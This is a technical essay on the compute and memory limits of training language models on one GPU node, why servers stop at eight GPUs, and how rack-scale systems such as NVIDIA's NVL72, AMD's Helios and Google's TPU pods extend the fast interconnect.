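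The blog post *Pre-training Small LMs* gives dataset sizes of 2 to 11 trillion tokens for models with 1B to 2B parameters. Training a 2B model on 2 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is the whole 90-day budget. By current practice, one H100 node can therefore pretrain a model of about 2B parameters in three months, or about 1B if the developer wants 4 trillion tokens. The estimate from the Chinchilla ratio was 14B.

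Even eight of the newer Rubin GPUs, at 4,000 TFLOP/s each and the same 40% utilisation, would take 1.8 years to train Llama 3 8B. Renting more nodes does not save money, because the run needs at least as many node-hours. At nanochat's price of $24 an hour for a node of eight H100s, 7.2 years would cost about $1.5 million. Ninety such nodes would finish in a month for the same price if they kept the same utilisation, which is hard to do over the slower network between nodes.

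Better training methods could shorten the run further. Magic's *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a recipe that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic, which develops coding models, says the recipe used around half as much compute as GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175B parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so half of its compute is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The H100 node would need 1.6 years for that, assuming it could hold the model.

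### Runs that did finish on one node

The best-documented single-node runs are meant to match GPT-2, a model from 2019. According to Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI trained the original on 32 TPU chips for a week at a cost of about $43,000. The nanochat project counts a model as equal to GPT-2 when it scores above 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests. In late January 2026, Karpathy reached that level in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. By early March it took 2.02 hours and $48. Most of that gain came from switching to NVIDIA's ClimbMix dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 hours. RepoPilot lists a record of 1.65 hours on March 14.

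Vergnes's model is about seven times the size of the nanochat model in the table of runs above and has a CORE score of 0.384. It trained on 17 tokens per parameter, which is close to the Chinchilla ratio but a tiny fraction of what commercial models of the same size train on.

The NanoGPT speedrun is another contest, with a simpler target. Contestants train a model on eight H100s until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, the level that llm.c's 124M model reached. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026 (METR, 2026).

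Most of the early speedup came from needing less text. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* preserves the contest's page from early 2025, when the record was about 3 minutes. The run was 15 times as fast as the original and used 0.73 billion tokens, about a fourteenth of the original 10 billion. Nearly all of its speedup came from improvements to the learning method, and the GPUs did arithmetic at roughly the same rate as before.

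In October 2026, the record fell from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) used the node's mostly idle CPUs to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens. The table lists the tokens that most often follow each short sequence. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The 6.7 seconds is therefore hard to compare with ordinary pretraining times, because much of what the model appears to know is stored in the table.

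It is unclear how much of this progress carries over to larger models. METR warns that training a model with 124M parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100B. There is some evidence that the gains carry over to moderate sizes. When the contest's organisers scaled their October 2024 recipe up to 1.5B parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for llm.c. That cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, while the same recipe had made the small model about 3.5 times as fast to train. Developers have since used Muon, an optimizer invented for the contest, to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

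*Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) reports much longer runs that trained 2B models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens in 8-bit precision, using RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards. The best model came close to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B for less than $6,900 of computing. The largest token budget corresponds to about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which would take the H100 node about two months at 16-bit precision, so a developer who can wait that long could do a similar run on one machine.

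MLPerf is an industry benchmark that times how long hardware takes to train a model to a set quality. Its single-node results are easy to misread. One of its tests is pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, chosen partly because it can run on one node, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025). In the 2026 round, the cloud company Nebius completed this test in 72 minutes on one server with eight B300s. Lambda, another cloud company, took 85 minutes with eight B200s, and 96 minutes for GPT-OSS 20B.

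These benchmark runs stop long before the model is fully trained. Training Llama 3 8B on its full 15 trillion tokens in 72 minutes would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly a thousand times the highest speed NVIDIA advertises for such a server at any precision. The benchmark helps compare nodes, but it is a poor guide to how long a real pretraining run would take.

### Why pretraining runs out of time and fine-tuning runs out of memory

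The largest model whose training state fits on eight 80 GB GPUs has about 40B parameters, and the H100 node could train it on about 100 billion tokens in 90 days. If a run has fewer tokens than that, any model that fits in memory will finish in time, so memory is the limit. With more tokens, the largest models that fit will not finish in time, and the developer has to choose a smaller one. Pretraining datasets now reach trillions of tokens, while fine-tuning datasets usually have between a few million and a few billion.

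The same rule gives the compute needed for fine-tuning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) multiplies 6 × parameters by the number of tokens in the dataset and the number of passes through it. Three passes over 100 million tokens with a 70B model take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 11 hours on the H100 node. But a 70B model's training state does not fit on those GPUs, so the run cannot start without offloading or another way to save memory.

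The most common way is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. The frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer moments, so they take 2 bytes per parameter instead of 12 to 16. A 70B model then needs 140 GB plus a little for the added matrices and fits easily.

LoRA saves much less time than memory. The frozen weights still take part in the forward pass, and the backward pass still carries gradients through them to reach the LoRA matrices in earlier layers. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, therefore includes an allowance for frozen weights in its estimates for LoRA runs. LoRA skips only the gradients of the frozen weights, which account for two of the six operations per parameter per token, so it saves at most a third of the work. LoRA runs are short anyway. In the 2026 MLPerf results that Wccftech charts, a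 server with eight of AMD's MI355X accelerators finished the benchmark's LoRA fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B in 8.3 minutes. Eight GB300s took 5.6 minutes, but eight GPUs in a GB300 rack occupy two nodes.

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning takes longer. The model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* estimates 10 operations per parameter for each generated token: 2 for the forward pass that generates the answers, 2 for a forward pass through a reference copy that keeps the model from drifting too far, and 6 for a normal training step.

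Even this understates the time, because the GPU generates text one token at a time. Kundu and colleagues note that this is mostly limited by memory speed, so the arithmetic units sit idle for much of it. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that such runs on one node of eight H100s took an average of about 12 hours for a 0.6B model, 22 hours for a 4B model and 38 hours for an 8B model. The largest model has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest but took only about three times as long, so arithmetic speed probably didn't limit the smaller runs.

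## Why one host seldom holds more than eight accelerators

A run that fits in memory but would take too long needs more accelerators, and the simplest place to add them is the same machine, where no traffic has to cross a network. But a machine nearly always has room for no more than eight. A few companies have built hosts with 16 or 32 GPUs, which can be used to test the usual explanations for the limit. The most useful test case is the DGX-2, which NVIDIA released in 2018 with 16 of its V100 GPUs. *NVSwitch and DGX-2* (Ishii, Foley and colleagues, 2018), written by the engineers who built the machine, describes its design in detail.

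### PCIe lanes and network cards

GPUs, network cards and solid-state drives all connect to the CPUs over PCIe, and a CPU has a fixed number of PCIe lanes. The DGX A100, NVIDIA's eight-GPU server of 2020, has two AMD processors with 128 lanes each, according to AMD's Raghu Nambiar in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Taps AMD's EPYC Enterprise CPUs for DGX A100 AI Accelerator*. The link between the processors uses some of those lanes, which leaves 128 to 160 for everything else. At 16 lanes each, eight GPUs and eight network cards, one per GPU, would need 256, and the drives need lanes too.

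Server designers get around the shortage with PCIe switches, chips that let several devices share one link to the CPU. NVIDIA advises companies building A100 servers to provide at least four 16-lane links between the two CPUs and the eight GPUs, so two GPUs share each link. It also recommends attaching the network cards and drives to switches close to the GPUs, because data can then pass between a card and a GPU without going through the CPU.

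The DGX-2 shows the effect of connecting 16 GPUs to one host. It had one 100 Gb/s network card for every two GPUs, or 50 Gb/s per GPU. The DGX A100 has one 200 Gb/s card per GPU, four times as much. Giving a 16-GPU server the same ratio would take 16 cards, and the cards and GPUs together would need 512 PCIe lanes from two CPUs. The DGX-2's GPUs also shared limited bandwidth to host memory, which is why each got 3 GB/s in the ZeRO-Infinity tests.

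The gap between PCIe and NVLink was already wide on the A100. In tests reported in NVIDIA's (2020) HGX A100 software guide, any GPU sends data to any other at about 270 GB/s over NVLink, but at 15 to 19 GB/s with direct transfers switched off.

The number of PCIe lanes is a soft limit, since a designer can add another layer of switches. But as devices are added, each device gets a smaller share of the same CPUs, which matters most to runs that offload to host memory or send a lot of data to other servers.

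### CPU cores and host memory

GPU servers usually have at most two CPU sockets, so doubling the number of GPUs in a host roughly halves the CPU cores and memory available to each GPU.

| Host | GPUs | CPU cores per GPU | Host memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-2 | 16 V100 | 3 | 94 GB |
| DGX A100, larger model | 8 A100 | 16 | 250 GB |
| HGX Rubin with one Vera CPU | 8 Rubin | 11 | 188 GB |
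| One tray of a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 4 Rubin | 44 | 750 GB |

NVIDIA advises pairing eight A100s with two of the fastest server CPUs available, and it also sells a board with only four A100s. It gives three reasons for choosing the smaller board. Some workloads, such as certain scientific applications, benefit from more CPU capacity, and four GPUs to two CPUs is "a more balanced ratio". Some data centres can supply only limited power to each rack. Some administrators also assign whole nodes to users, so smaller nodes let them serve more people.

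A larger host can also leave more hardware idle. AIwire's *GigaIO's New SuperNode Takes-off with Record Breaking AMD GPU Performance* (2023) reports that sites often reserve GPU servers for GPU jobs, which leaves the servers' CPUs and memory idle when no such job is running.

None of this would stop a developer who trains entirely on the GPUs, because the CPUs then have little to do. Three cores per GPU could be enough to train a language model on already tokenized text, but would be very few for a system like MegaTrain, which runs the whole Adam update on the CPU.

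### Ports on the GPUs and the switch chips

A V100 has six NVLink connections, so in an eight-GPU server it can't be wired directly to all seven other GPUs. In the DGX-1, NVIDIA's first eight-GPU server, some pairs had no direct link. Direct wiring also divides a GPU's bandwidth among the GPUs it connects to. On NVIDIA's four-GPU A100 board, which has no switches, each pair gets 200 GB/s, counting both directions. On the eight-GPU board, which has switches, any pair can use the full 600 GB/s.

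The first NVSwitch chip, which NVIDIA introduced with the DGX-2, had 18 ports. Ishii and colleagues show how many of these chips a given number of GPUs needs. Eight V100s have a total of 48 links, and three chips have 54 ports, so three chips can join eight GPUs at full speed. The DGX-2 has 16 GPUs, with eight GPUs and six chips on each of two boards. Every chip uses eight ports for the GPUs on its own board and eight to reach the matching chip on the other board, leaving two unused. The DGX-2 therefore has 12 chips, four times as many as eight GPUs need, mainly because half of the working ports carry traffic between the boards.

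Longer signal paths also make a large host harder to build. The DGX-2 saves board space and power by omitting repeaters, the chips that refresh a signal partway along its path. To manage without them, NVIDIA designed special connectors and shortened the paths from the switches toward the other board, which made the paths to the GPUs longer.

In its guide to Fabric Manager, the software that configures the switches, NVIDIA (2019) describes how each later generation wires them, and it has since updated the guide to cover generations up to the B300. An A100 board has six switch chips, and a server maker can still connect two boards over NVLink. The H100 board has four switch chips and the B200 and B300 boards have two each, but none of these three can connect to a second board over NVLink.

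On the B200 and B300 boards, each of the eight GPUs runs nine NVLink links to each of the two switch chips. These links fill all 72 ports on each chip, so connecting a second board would require more switch chips on both. The number of chips is a design choice, and NVLink can connect more than eight GPUs. The NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs with the same generation of switch because each chip takes only one link from each GPU.

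### Power, heat and weight

The DGX-2 draws up to 10 kW, weighs 154 kg and is ten rack units (44 cm) high. Its fans move 1,000 cubic feet of air a minute. The air passes over the GPUs before it reaches the switch chips, so those chips need full-height heatsinks. According to NVIDIA, the eight-GPU DGX A100 draws up to 6.5 kW and weighs 123 kg. It takes up six rack units and puts less strain on a data centre built for ordinary servers.

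GPUs draw much more power now. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* lists about 24 kW for eight Rubin GPUs, or 3 kW per GPU including its share of the rest of the server, compared with 0.6 kW for the DGX-2. A Rubin server with 16 GPUs built the same way would draw nearly 50 kW, about as much as five DGX-2s.

Power and space don't explain the number eight very well. Supermicro makes a liquid-cooled server that fits eight Rubin GPUs into two rack units, and up to nine of these servers fit in a rack. Two of them hold 16 GPUs, as many as a DGX-2, in less than half the height. If a data centre can cool 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack, it can cool 16 in one chassis. Heat was a better explanation in 2020, when most servers were air-cooled.

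### Addresses, firmware and drivers

When a server starts, its firmware (the BIOS) finds every PCIe device and assigns each one a range of physical addresses, so that the CPU and other devices can read and write its memory. A GPU with 64 GB of memory needs a range at least that large. *Scaling to 32 GPUs on a Novel Composable System Architecture* (Ihnotic, 2024) describes how engineers at GigaIO, which makes PCIe networks, attached 32 AMD MI210 GPUs to one server. The GPUs needed 2 TB of addresses in total. Some BIOS versions allocated addresses so inefficiently that the requirement could double, and CPUs can offer only a limited range.

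GigaIO had to work with the server vendors on the BIOS, and then with AMD and NVIDIA on their drivers, which had built-in limits on the number of GPUs. AMD and NVIDIA included the changes in their standard releases (ROCm 5.7 and CUDA 12.3), and the drivers now support up to 64 GPUs on one host. PyTorch and TensorFlow also needed changes.

These limits were real but temporary. Nobody had tested a host with 32 GPUs, so nobody had written software for one. Address space is probably even less of a limit now. Eight Rubin GPUs have 2.3 TB of memory, more than GigaIO's 32 MI210s combined, so any firmware that maps all of it for an eight-GPU Rubin server already avoids the problem GigaIO ran into.

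### One fault, one machine

NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide lists NVSwitch errors that are always fatal to the whole fabric. After one, the operator must shut down everything running on the GPUs and either restart the host or reset all of the GPUs and switches. If a GPU fails to start, however, the software leaves it out and connects the rest. On an A100 machine, an operator can also choose to run without a broken switch chip and its partner, at five sixths of the normal bandwidth. The H100 systems dropped that option, and programs will not launch if a switch is missing. These fallbacks apply only when the machine starts up, not when a fault occurs during a run.

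The cost of such faults grows with the size of the host. Suppose each GPU brings a rate λ of faults that stop its host, and each repair takes R hours. A host with N GPUs then stops about λN times an hour, so the share of its time it loses is about

λ × N × R.

If each GPU has a fault that takes down its host once every 50,000 hours, and each repair takes ten hours, an eight-GPU host is down 0.16% of the time and a 16-GPU host 0.32%. With these illustrative numbers, the difference isn't much of a reason to build smaller machines. It would matter more if faults were more frequent or repairs slower, and it matters to a cloud company that rents one machine to several customers. A single run that spans many hosts gains little from smaller ones, because a fault in any host usually interrupts the run.

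### Sixteen GPUs, and back to eight

None of these limits rules out 16 GPUs in one host, as the DGX-2 shows. Ishii and colleagues at NVIDIA compared it with two DGX-1 servers, which also have 16 V100s in total but had to exchange data with each other over InfiniBand. The DGX-2 was twice as fast on a physics simulation and on training a recommendation system, 2.4 times as fast on a weather model, and 2.7 times as fast on training a mixture-of-experts language model. In a separate test, AllReduce ran at three to eight times the bandwidth, depending on message size.

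NVIDIA picked these workloads because they communicate heavily, which favoured the DGX-2, as did the slow network between the DGX-1s. Each DGX-1 had four 100 Gb/s links, which again comes to 50 Gb/s per GPU, and V100s could exchange data about 24 times as fast over NVLink. Two servers with better networking would have come closer to the DGX-2's performance.

The DGX-2 was also expensive. The Next Platform's *Ampere DGX Servers Pack A Wallop, Including AMD Epyc CPUs* gives its price as $399,000, compared with $149,000 for a DGX-1 with V100s. A buyer paid about a third more than for two DGX-1s and got more than twice the speed on work that suited it, but much less benefit on other work.

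In 2020 NVIDIA replaced both machines with the DGX A100, which had eight GPUs and cost $199,000. The Next Platform guessed, reasonably but wrongly, that the switch chips had limited it to eight. Each A100 had twice the NVLink bandwidth of a V100, so a chip with the same total bandwidth could serve only half as many GPUs. But in the datasheet for its A100 boards, NVIDIA (2020) lists a 16-GPU version with all GPUs connected at the full 600 GB/s, and its software guide describes combining two eight-GPU boards into "a powerful 16-GPU single node". NVIDIA could have built a 16-GPU DGX A100 but left that machine to others.

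NVIDIA does not seem to have explained why it stopped at eight GPUs in the DGX A100. The launch presentation, *DGX A100* (Boyle, Lamb and Jayavant), called the machine "one universal building block" for analytics, training and inference (running a finished model), but gave no reason for the number. The closest thing to an explanation concerns the CPUs. Charlie Boyle, who ran NVIDIA's DGX business, told The Next Platform that AMD won the contract because of its PCIe 4.0 support and its 128 cores. Intel's chips had PCIe 3.0, which The Next Platform thought too slow for the server's 200 Gb/s network ports. The new server gave each GPU five times as many CPU cores and four times as much network bandwidth as the DGX-2 did, and both shares would have halved with 16 GPUs.

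One plausible reason for choosing eight GPUs over 16 is that the network had partly caught up by 2020. NVLink between two A100s was 12 times as fast as the network card, down from 24 times for the V100s in a DGX-1, so splitting 16 GPUs across two servers slowed communication less than before. A standard eight-GPU unit was also cheaper to buy initially and easier to sell to customers who wanted it for several kinds of work. NVIDIA's reasons for recommending a four-GPU board over an eight-GPU one apply equally here. These explanations are inferences, and it may instead be that too few customers wanted the DGX-2.

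The later DGX machines, with the H100, B200, B300 and now Rubin, have all had eight GPUs. From the H100 on, server makers could no longer build 16-GPU hosts with NVIDIA's boards, because the boards lacked the necessary connection.

### Google's 16 and GigaIO's 32

Google's a2-megagpu-16g, announced in 2020, has 16 A100s connected through NVSwitch, with 640 GB of GPU memory in total. NVIDIA gives its system memory as 1.3 TB. ServeTheHome's *Google Cloud NVIDIA A100 Instance Launched* concluded that the machine was in effect two DGX A100 boards joined together, although NVIDIA had shown only the eight-GPU version at launch a month earlier. According to the third-party listing *Google Compute Engine Machine Type a2-megagpu-16g*, it has 96 virtual CPUs, or six per GPU, about the same ratio as the DGX-2.

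Google also rented the same GPUs in groups of one, two, four or eight, so customers who needed fewer did not have to pay for 16. A cloud company is probably the best owner for a large host, because it can divide the machine and rent out the parts. Google still followed NVIDIA back to eight GPUs per machine with the H100. According to NVIDIA, Google's newest design, the A5X, uses Vera Rubin NVL72 racks.

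Servers that hold GPUs as ordinary PCIe cards were another exception. When NVIDIA released a PCIe version of the A100, Digital Engineering's *System Makers Unveil NVIDIA A100-Powered Servers* reported that the card would allow servers with ten or more GPUs. These cards have no NVSwitch between them. Denneman finds that GPUs connected only by PCIe suit separate jobs better than one job that requires close cooperation, because the path between them is slow and its speed varies with other traffic.

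GigaIO's SuperNODE went furthest, connecting one thin server with two AMD CPUs to 32 MI210 GPUs, or 24 A100s, in separate boxes. The boxes attach through FabreX, the company's PCIe network. The operating system treats every GPU as if it were inside the server, so programs written for one machine run without changes. The developer of a fluid-dynamics program used all 2 TB of the GPUs' memory to simulate a Concorde in flight with 40 billion grid cells in 33 hours.

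Scaling depended on how much the GPUs had to communicate. AIwire reports that Hashcat, a password-cracking program that gives each GPU independent work, ran 32 times as fast on 32 GPUs as on one. Training ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, lost about 1% of its efficiency for each GPU added and ran at 70% of ideal speed with all 32. AIwire reports that GPUs spread over several servers reach 50% of ideal speed or less, but it does not describe the servers or their network.

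Ihnotic tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on the same kind of machine.

| GPUs | Training time | Speed compared with 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 h 5 min | 1.0 |
| 16 | 10 h 4 min | 1.9 |
| 32 | 4 h 59 min | 3.8 |

That is 96% of ideal scaling from eight GPUs to 32, a good result that Ihnotic calls perfect. He does not say how the work was divided, but a model that small was probably trained with data parallelism, where the GPUs exchange gradients only once per step. The links between the GPUs were slow, and he measured about 25 GB/s between pairs. At that rate, the 88 MB that each GPU sends in one tensor-parallel exchange of the small GPT-2 example would take at least 3.5 milliseconds, and the GPUs in that example had only 1.5 milliseconds of computing between exchanges. If a model were too large for one GPU, the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting for data from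 each other.

GigaIO removed the address-space and driver limits, along with the power and space limits of a single chassis, but it had to give up NVLink to do so. That is the wrong trade for training large models. The company has since moved toward other uses. At a 2025 conference, its chief executive presented the SuperNODE as an inference system, according to Converge Digest's *GigaIO Showcases SuperNODE Scale Up Fabric for AI*.

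### Eight GPUs on a board, four on a tray

Two kinds of Rubin host are now on sale. The HGX Rubin board has eight GPUs, like its predecessors. Server makers can pair it with x86 CPUs, as NVIDIA does in its own DGX version, or with one of NVIDIA's 88-core Vera CPUs. Each GPU still connects to the host over 16 PCIe lanes, now fifth-generation, according to ServeTheHome. That is four times the bandwidth a V100 had to its host, while NVLink bandwidth per GPU grew twelvefold over the same period, from 300 GB/s to 3.6 TB/s.

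The other kind is the compute tray of the NVL72 rack. It holds four Rubin GPUs and two Vera CPUs, or two GPUs per CPU, the ratio NVIDIA called more balanced in 2020. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives the tray's NVLink bandwidth as 14.4 TB/s, so each GPU has the same 3.6 TB/s as on the eight-GPU board. The tray can be small because its GPUs reach the rest of the rack over NVLink, so designers no longer have to crowd GPUs into one chassis to give them fast links. Each tray also adds its own CPUs, host memory and network cards, so these resources grow with the number of GPUs.

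Four-GPU hosts are also spreading beyond NVL72 racks. Dell's XE8812 server uses a related design that NVIDIA calls NVL4, with 176 CPU cores, up from 144 in the previous generation. According to Converge Digest's *Dell Unveils Vera Rubin Rack Supporting 144 GPUs*, Dell aims the server at scientific computing as well as AI training. A full rack would hold 36 of these hosts.

The smaller host, a tray with four Rubin GPUs, has 1.15 TB of GPU memory. That is enough for the training state of a 72B model at 16 bytes per parameter, half the size that fits on the GPUs of the eight-GPU server. But the tray also has 3 TB of host memory, twice as much as the eight-GPU server with a Vera CPU. Counting both kinds of memory, the tray could hold the training state of a 260B model, compared with 240B for the larger server.

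## Extending the fast interconnect across a rack

The four Rubin GPUs on a tray can also help train a model far too big for the tray, because NVLink connects them to the 68 GPUs on the other 17 trays. NVIDIA shipped the first rack of this kind, the GB200 NVL72, in 2024. The third generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has shipped, according to NVIDIA's November 2026 quarterly results.

### How 72 GPUs share one set of switches

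A GB200 rack has nine switch trays with two switch chips each. Each of its 72 Blackwell GPUs has 18 NVLink connections, one to each chip, so data going from any GPU to any other crosses exactly one chip. A GPU sending a large block spreads it over all 18 connections, which together carry 0.9 TB/s in each direction.

Each GPU divides its 0.9 TB/s of sending bandwidth among the GPUs it is sending to. If the experts of a mixture-of-experts model span the whole rack, each GPU sends to the 71 others at once, at about 13 GB/s each. The switches don't slow this further, since they have enough ports to carry every GPU's traffic at the same time.

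Each tray runs its own operating system, so sharing memory between trays takes three kinds of address, which NVIDIA's guide to multi-node NVLink describes. Programs use virtual addresses, the GPU's memory chips use physical addresses, and fabric addresses refer to the same memory on every node in the rack. When a process shares a block of memory, its node maps the block's virtual addresses to physical addresses, and those to fabric addresses. The node importing the block maps its own virtual addresses to the same fabric addresses. When a program on that node reads one of these virtual addresses, the GPU detects that the data belongs to another GPU and sends the request as NVLink packets. The operating systems have to coordinate only while they set up the mapping.

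The guide also describes a version of the GB200 system that spreads the 72 GPUs over two racks of 36, which suits data centres that cannot power or cool the full rack. Each rack has its own nine switch trays, so the pair needs 36 switch chips instead of 18. Half of the ports on each chip lead to the other rack. NVIDIA's DGX-2 likewise used half of its working switch ports to connect its two boards.

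### Blackwell and Rubin racks

The table compares the first rack with the newest. The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's description of its Vera Rubin POD and from its product page for the rack.

| | GB200 NVL72 (Blackwell) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink per GPU, both directions | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| NVLink per rack | 130 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Switch chips | 18 | 36 |
| Accelerator memory | 13.4 TB | 20.7 TB |
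| Host memory | 17 TB | 54 TB |
| Scale-out network per GPU, both directions | 0.1 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |
| Power | 120 to 145 kW | about 180 kW |

NVIDIA has published different NVLink speeds for Rubin. The POD description gives 3.6 TB/s per GPU, while the product page lists 3 TB/s, or 216 TB/s for the rack. The product page also lists the GPU's memory bandwidth as 19.2 TB/s, while NVIDIA gives 22 TB/s elsewhere. NVIDIA doesn't explain the differences. If the lower NVLink figure describes the racks now shipping, a Rubin GPU exchanges data with its neighbours 1.7 times as fast as a Blackwell GPU does.

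The GB300 version of the Blackwell rack already had 20.7 TB of memory, so the memory increase is smaller than it looks. The scale-out network improved more. NVLink was 18 times as fast as that network in the GB200 rack and is about eight times as fast in the Rubin rack, so communicating outside the NVLink domain slows a run less than it used to. In the eight-GPU Rubin server, NVLink is still 18 times as fast as the network.

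The Rubin power figure is rough. The product page gives only the number of Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW "AI factory", 40,000, which works out to 2.5 kW each and 180 kW for 72. That includes a share of the power for cooling and the rest of the building, so the rack itself could draw less. But NVIDIA recommends supplying racks with less than their maximum power, which it says makes room for up to 30% more GPUs, so a rack at full load could draw more than 180 kW.

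### Other ways to build a large domain

AMD's competitor to the NVL72 is Helios, a double-width rack that also connects 72 GPUs through switches. Each of its MI455X GPUs has 432 GB of memory, 50% more than a Rubin GPU. AMD gives the rack's total scale-up bandwidth as 260 TB/s, the same as the Rubin NVL72's.

Amazon's Trainium2 system joined 64 chips in a torus, a grid in which each chip connects only to its nearest neighbours and the edges wrap around. Its Trainium3 system instead joins up to 144 chips through switches. Amazon probably made the change for mixture-of-experts models, whose all-to-all exchanges run much better through switches than over a torus. Trainium3 chips are smaller than NVIDIA's, with 144 GB of memory each, so 144 of them have the same total memory as 72 Rubin GPUs.

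Huawei's CloudMatrix384 is the largest of the switched systems. It joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators, in 48 nodes of eight, through two layers of switches and optical links. Optical signals can travel much farther than electrical ones at these speeds, so Huawei could spread the machine over 16 racks. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in April 2025 that the system uses 6,912 optical transceivers and draws about 560 kW, nearly four times as much as a GB200 rack. That is about 35 kW per rack, which many more buildings can cool. By the same estimate, it uses 2.3 times as much power per unit of arithmetic as the NVIDIA rack, partly because its chips are made with an older process. Each accelerator has about 0.4 TB/s of bandwidth in each direction, less than half of what a Blackwell GPU has.

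Google's domains are far larger. A pod of its Ironwood TPUs, announced in 2025, holds 9,216 chips. Each rack holds a cube of 64 chips, four along each side, joined by copper links. Optical links connect the faces of each cube to other cubes through switches that steer the light with mirrors. The switches set up connections that stay fixed until Google rearranges them, which it can do to form tori of different shapes or to leave out a broken cube. They don't read the data or route individual messages.

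Each TPU needs only six links however big the torus grows, which is why the domain can reach thousands of chips. But a message between distant chips has to pass through all the chips between them. In a torus of 16 × 24 × 24 chips, two randomly chosen chips are 16 links apart on average, so an all-to-all exchange across the whole pod could run at no more than a sixteenth of the chips' total link bandwidth. Within a single 64-chip cube that wraps around, the average distance is three links and the limit is a third. Exchanges between neighbouring chips, such as those in pipeline parallelism, avoid this reduction. Anyone training on a TPU pod therefore has to lay out the model so that chips that exchange a lot of data are close together.

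| System | Accelerators in one domain | Connection | Accelerator memory | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | switches, copper | 20.7 TB | 1.3T |
| AMD Helios | 72 | switches, copper | 31 TB | 1.9T |
| Trainium3 | 144 | switches | 20.7 TB | 1.3T |
| CloudMatrix384 | 384 | switches, optical | 49 TB | 3.1T |
| Ironwood pod | 9,216 | torus, copper and optical | 1,770 TB | 110T |

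The last column assumes that only the training state takes up memory, as in the earlier table for NVIDIA machines. The number of accelerators is a poor guide to what a domain can do. The Ironwood pod has 128 times as many chips as the NVIDIA rack, but not every pair of its chips can communicate at full speed.

### The reach of copper and the cost of light

An electrical signal weakens as it travels along a wire, and it weakens faster at higher data rates. At the 200 Gb/s that each pair of wires carries in the newest racks, plain copper works over a metre or two. According to NVIDIA's POD description, the rack's NVLink spine has about 5,000 copper cables totalling over two miles, or around 65 cm each on average. So the designers have to pack all 72 GPUs close together, which concentrates their power draw and heat in one cabinet.

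In *Nvidia*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe NVIDIA's policy as using copper wherever it can and optics only where it must. They see the same reasoning in NVIDIA's new rack of 256 CPUs, which is so dense that it needs liquid cooling. They say the savings from copper links more than pay for the cooling.

The Rubin rack has about 5,000 cables, as the Blackwell rack did, but gets twice the bandwidth by sending data both ways over each pair of wires at once. This method can't provide a second doubling, and Patel and colleagues report that NVIDIA has been unable to double the speed of each pair again.

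Optical links remove the distance limit but use more power. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, said at its 2024 conference that using optics to drive the NVLink spine would have added 20 kW to the GB200 rack, about a sixth of its power. At 130 TB/s, that is about 19 picojoules per bit. At the same energy per bit, a Rubin rack would need 40 kW for optics.

Patel and colleagues concluded that the parts for a 576-GPU system, built from GB200 racks and connected with the plug-in transceivers ordinarily used in data-centre networks, would cost too much for the system to make economic sense.

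The industry hopes to use co-packaged optics, which puts the converter between electricity and light in the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal then travels only millimetres, which saves much of the power. NVIDIA already uses co-packaged optics in switches for the scale-out network. It plans to bring the technology to NVLink with Feynman, the GPU generation due in 2028, but how widely NVLink will use it is unsettled. NVIDIA says that the Feynman racks will offer both copper and co-packaged optics for scaling up. Patel and colleagues report that Huang told financial analysts the largest Feynman system would be entirely optical, but they themselves expect copper inside each rack and light only between racks.

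Optics need not be expensive when only some of the links use them. In Google's systems built from the TPU v4, an earlier chip with a similar design, the optical parts account for under 5% of the cost and under 3% of the power (Jouppi et al., 2023). Three quarters of the links in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube can be copper. A fully switched domain that spans several racks doesn't get this saving, because every GPU must be able to send all of its traffic out of the rack.

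### Switch ports

Even with perfect cables, the switch chips limit how many GPUs a domain can hold. For data to cross only one chip between any two GPUs, each chip needs at least one port per GPU, so the domain can't have more GPUs than a chip has ports. Patel and colleagues report that the current NVLink switch has 144 ports of 200 Gb/s each.

A Rubin GPU has 72 lanes of that speed. The number of switch chips a domain needs is

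GPUs × lanes per GPU ÷ ports per chip.

Connecting 72 GPUs takes 36 switch chips, with two lanes from each GPU to every chip. The design supports at most 144 GPUs, which takes 72 chips with one lane from each GPU to every chip.

A larger domain needs a second layer of switches. Each chip in the first layer uses half of its ports for GPUs and half for the second layer, so the first layer needs twice as many chips per GPU as a single-layer network, and the second layer needs half as many chips as the first. Joining 576 GPUs at full speed would take 864 chips, or 1.5 per GPU, compared with 0.5 per GPU in the Rubin rack. It would also take 41,472 lanes between the two layers, most of which would have to be optical because they run between racks. Giving the connections between racks less bandwidth saves chips, but then GPUs in different racks can't exchange data at full speed.

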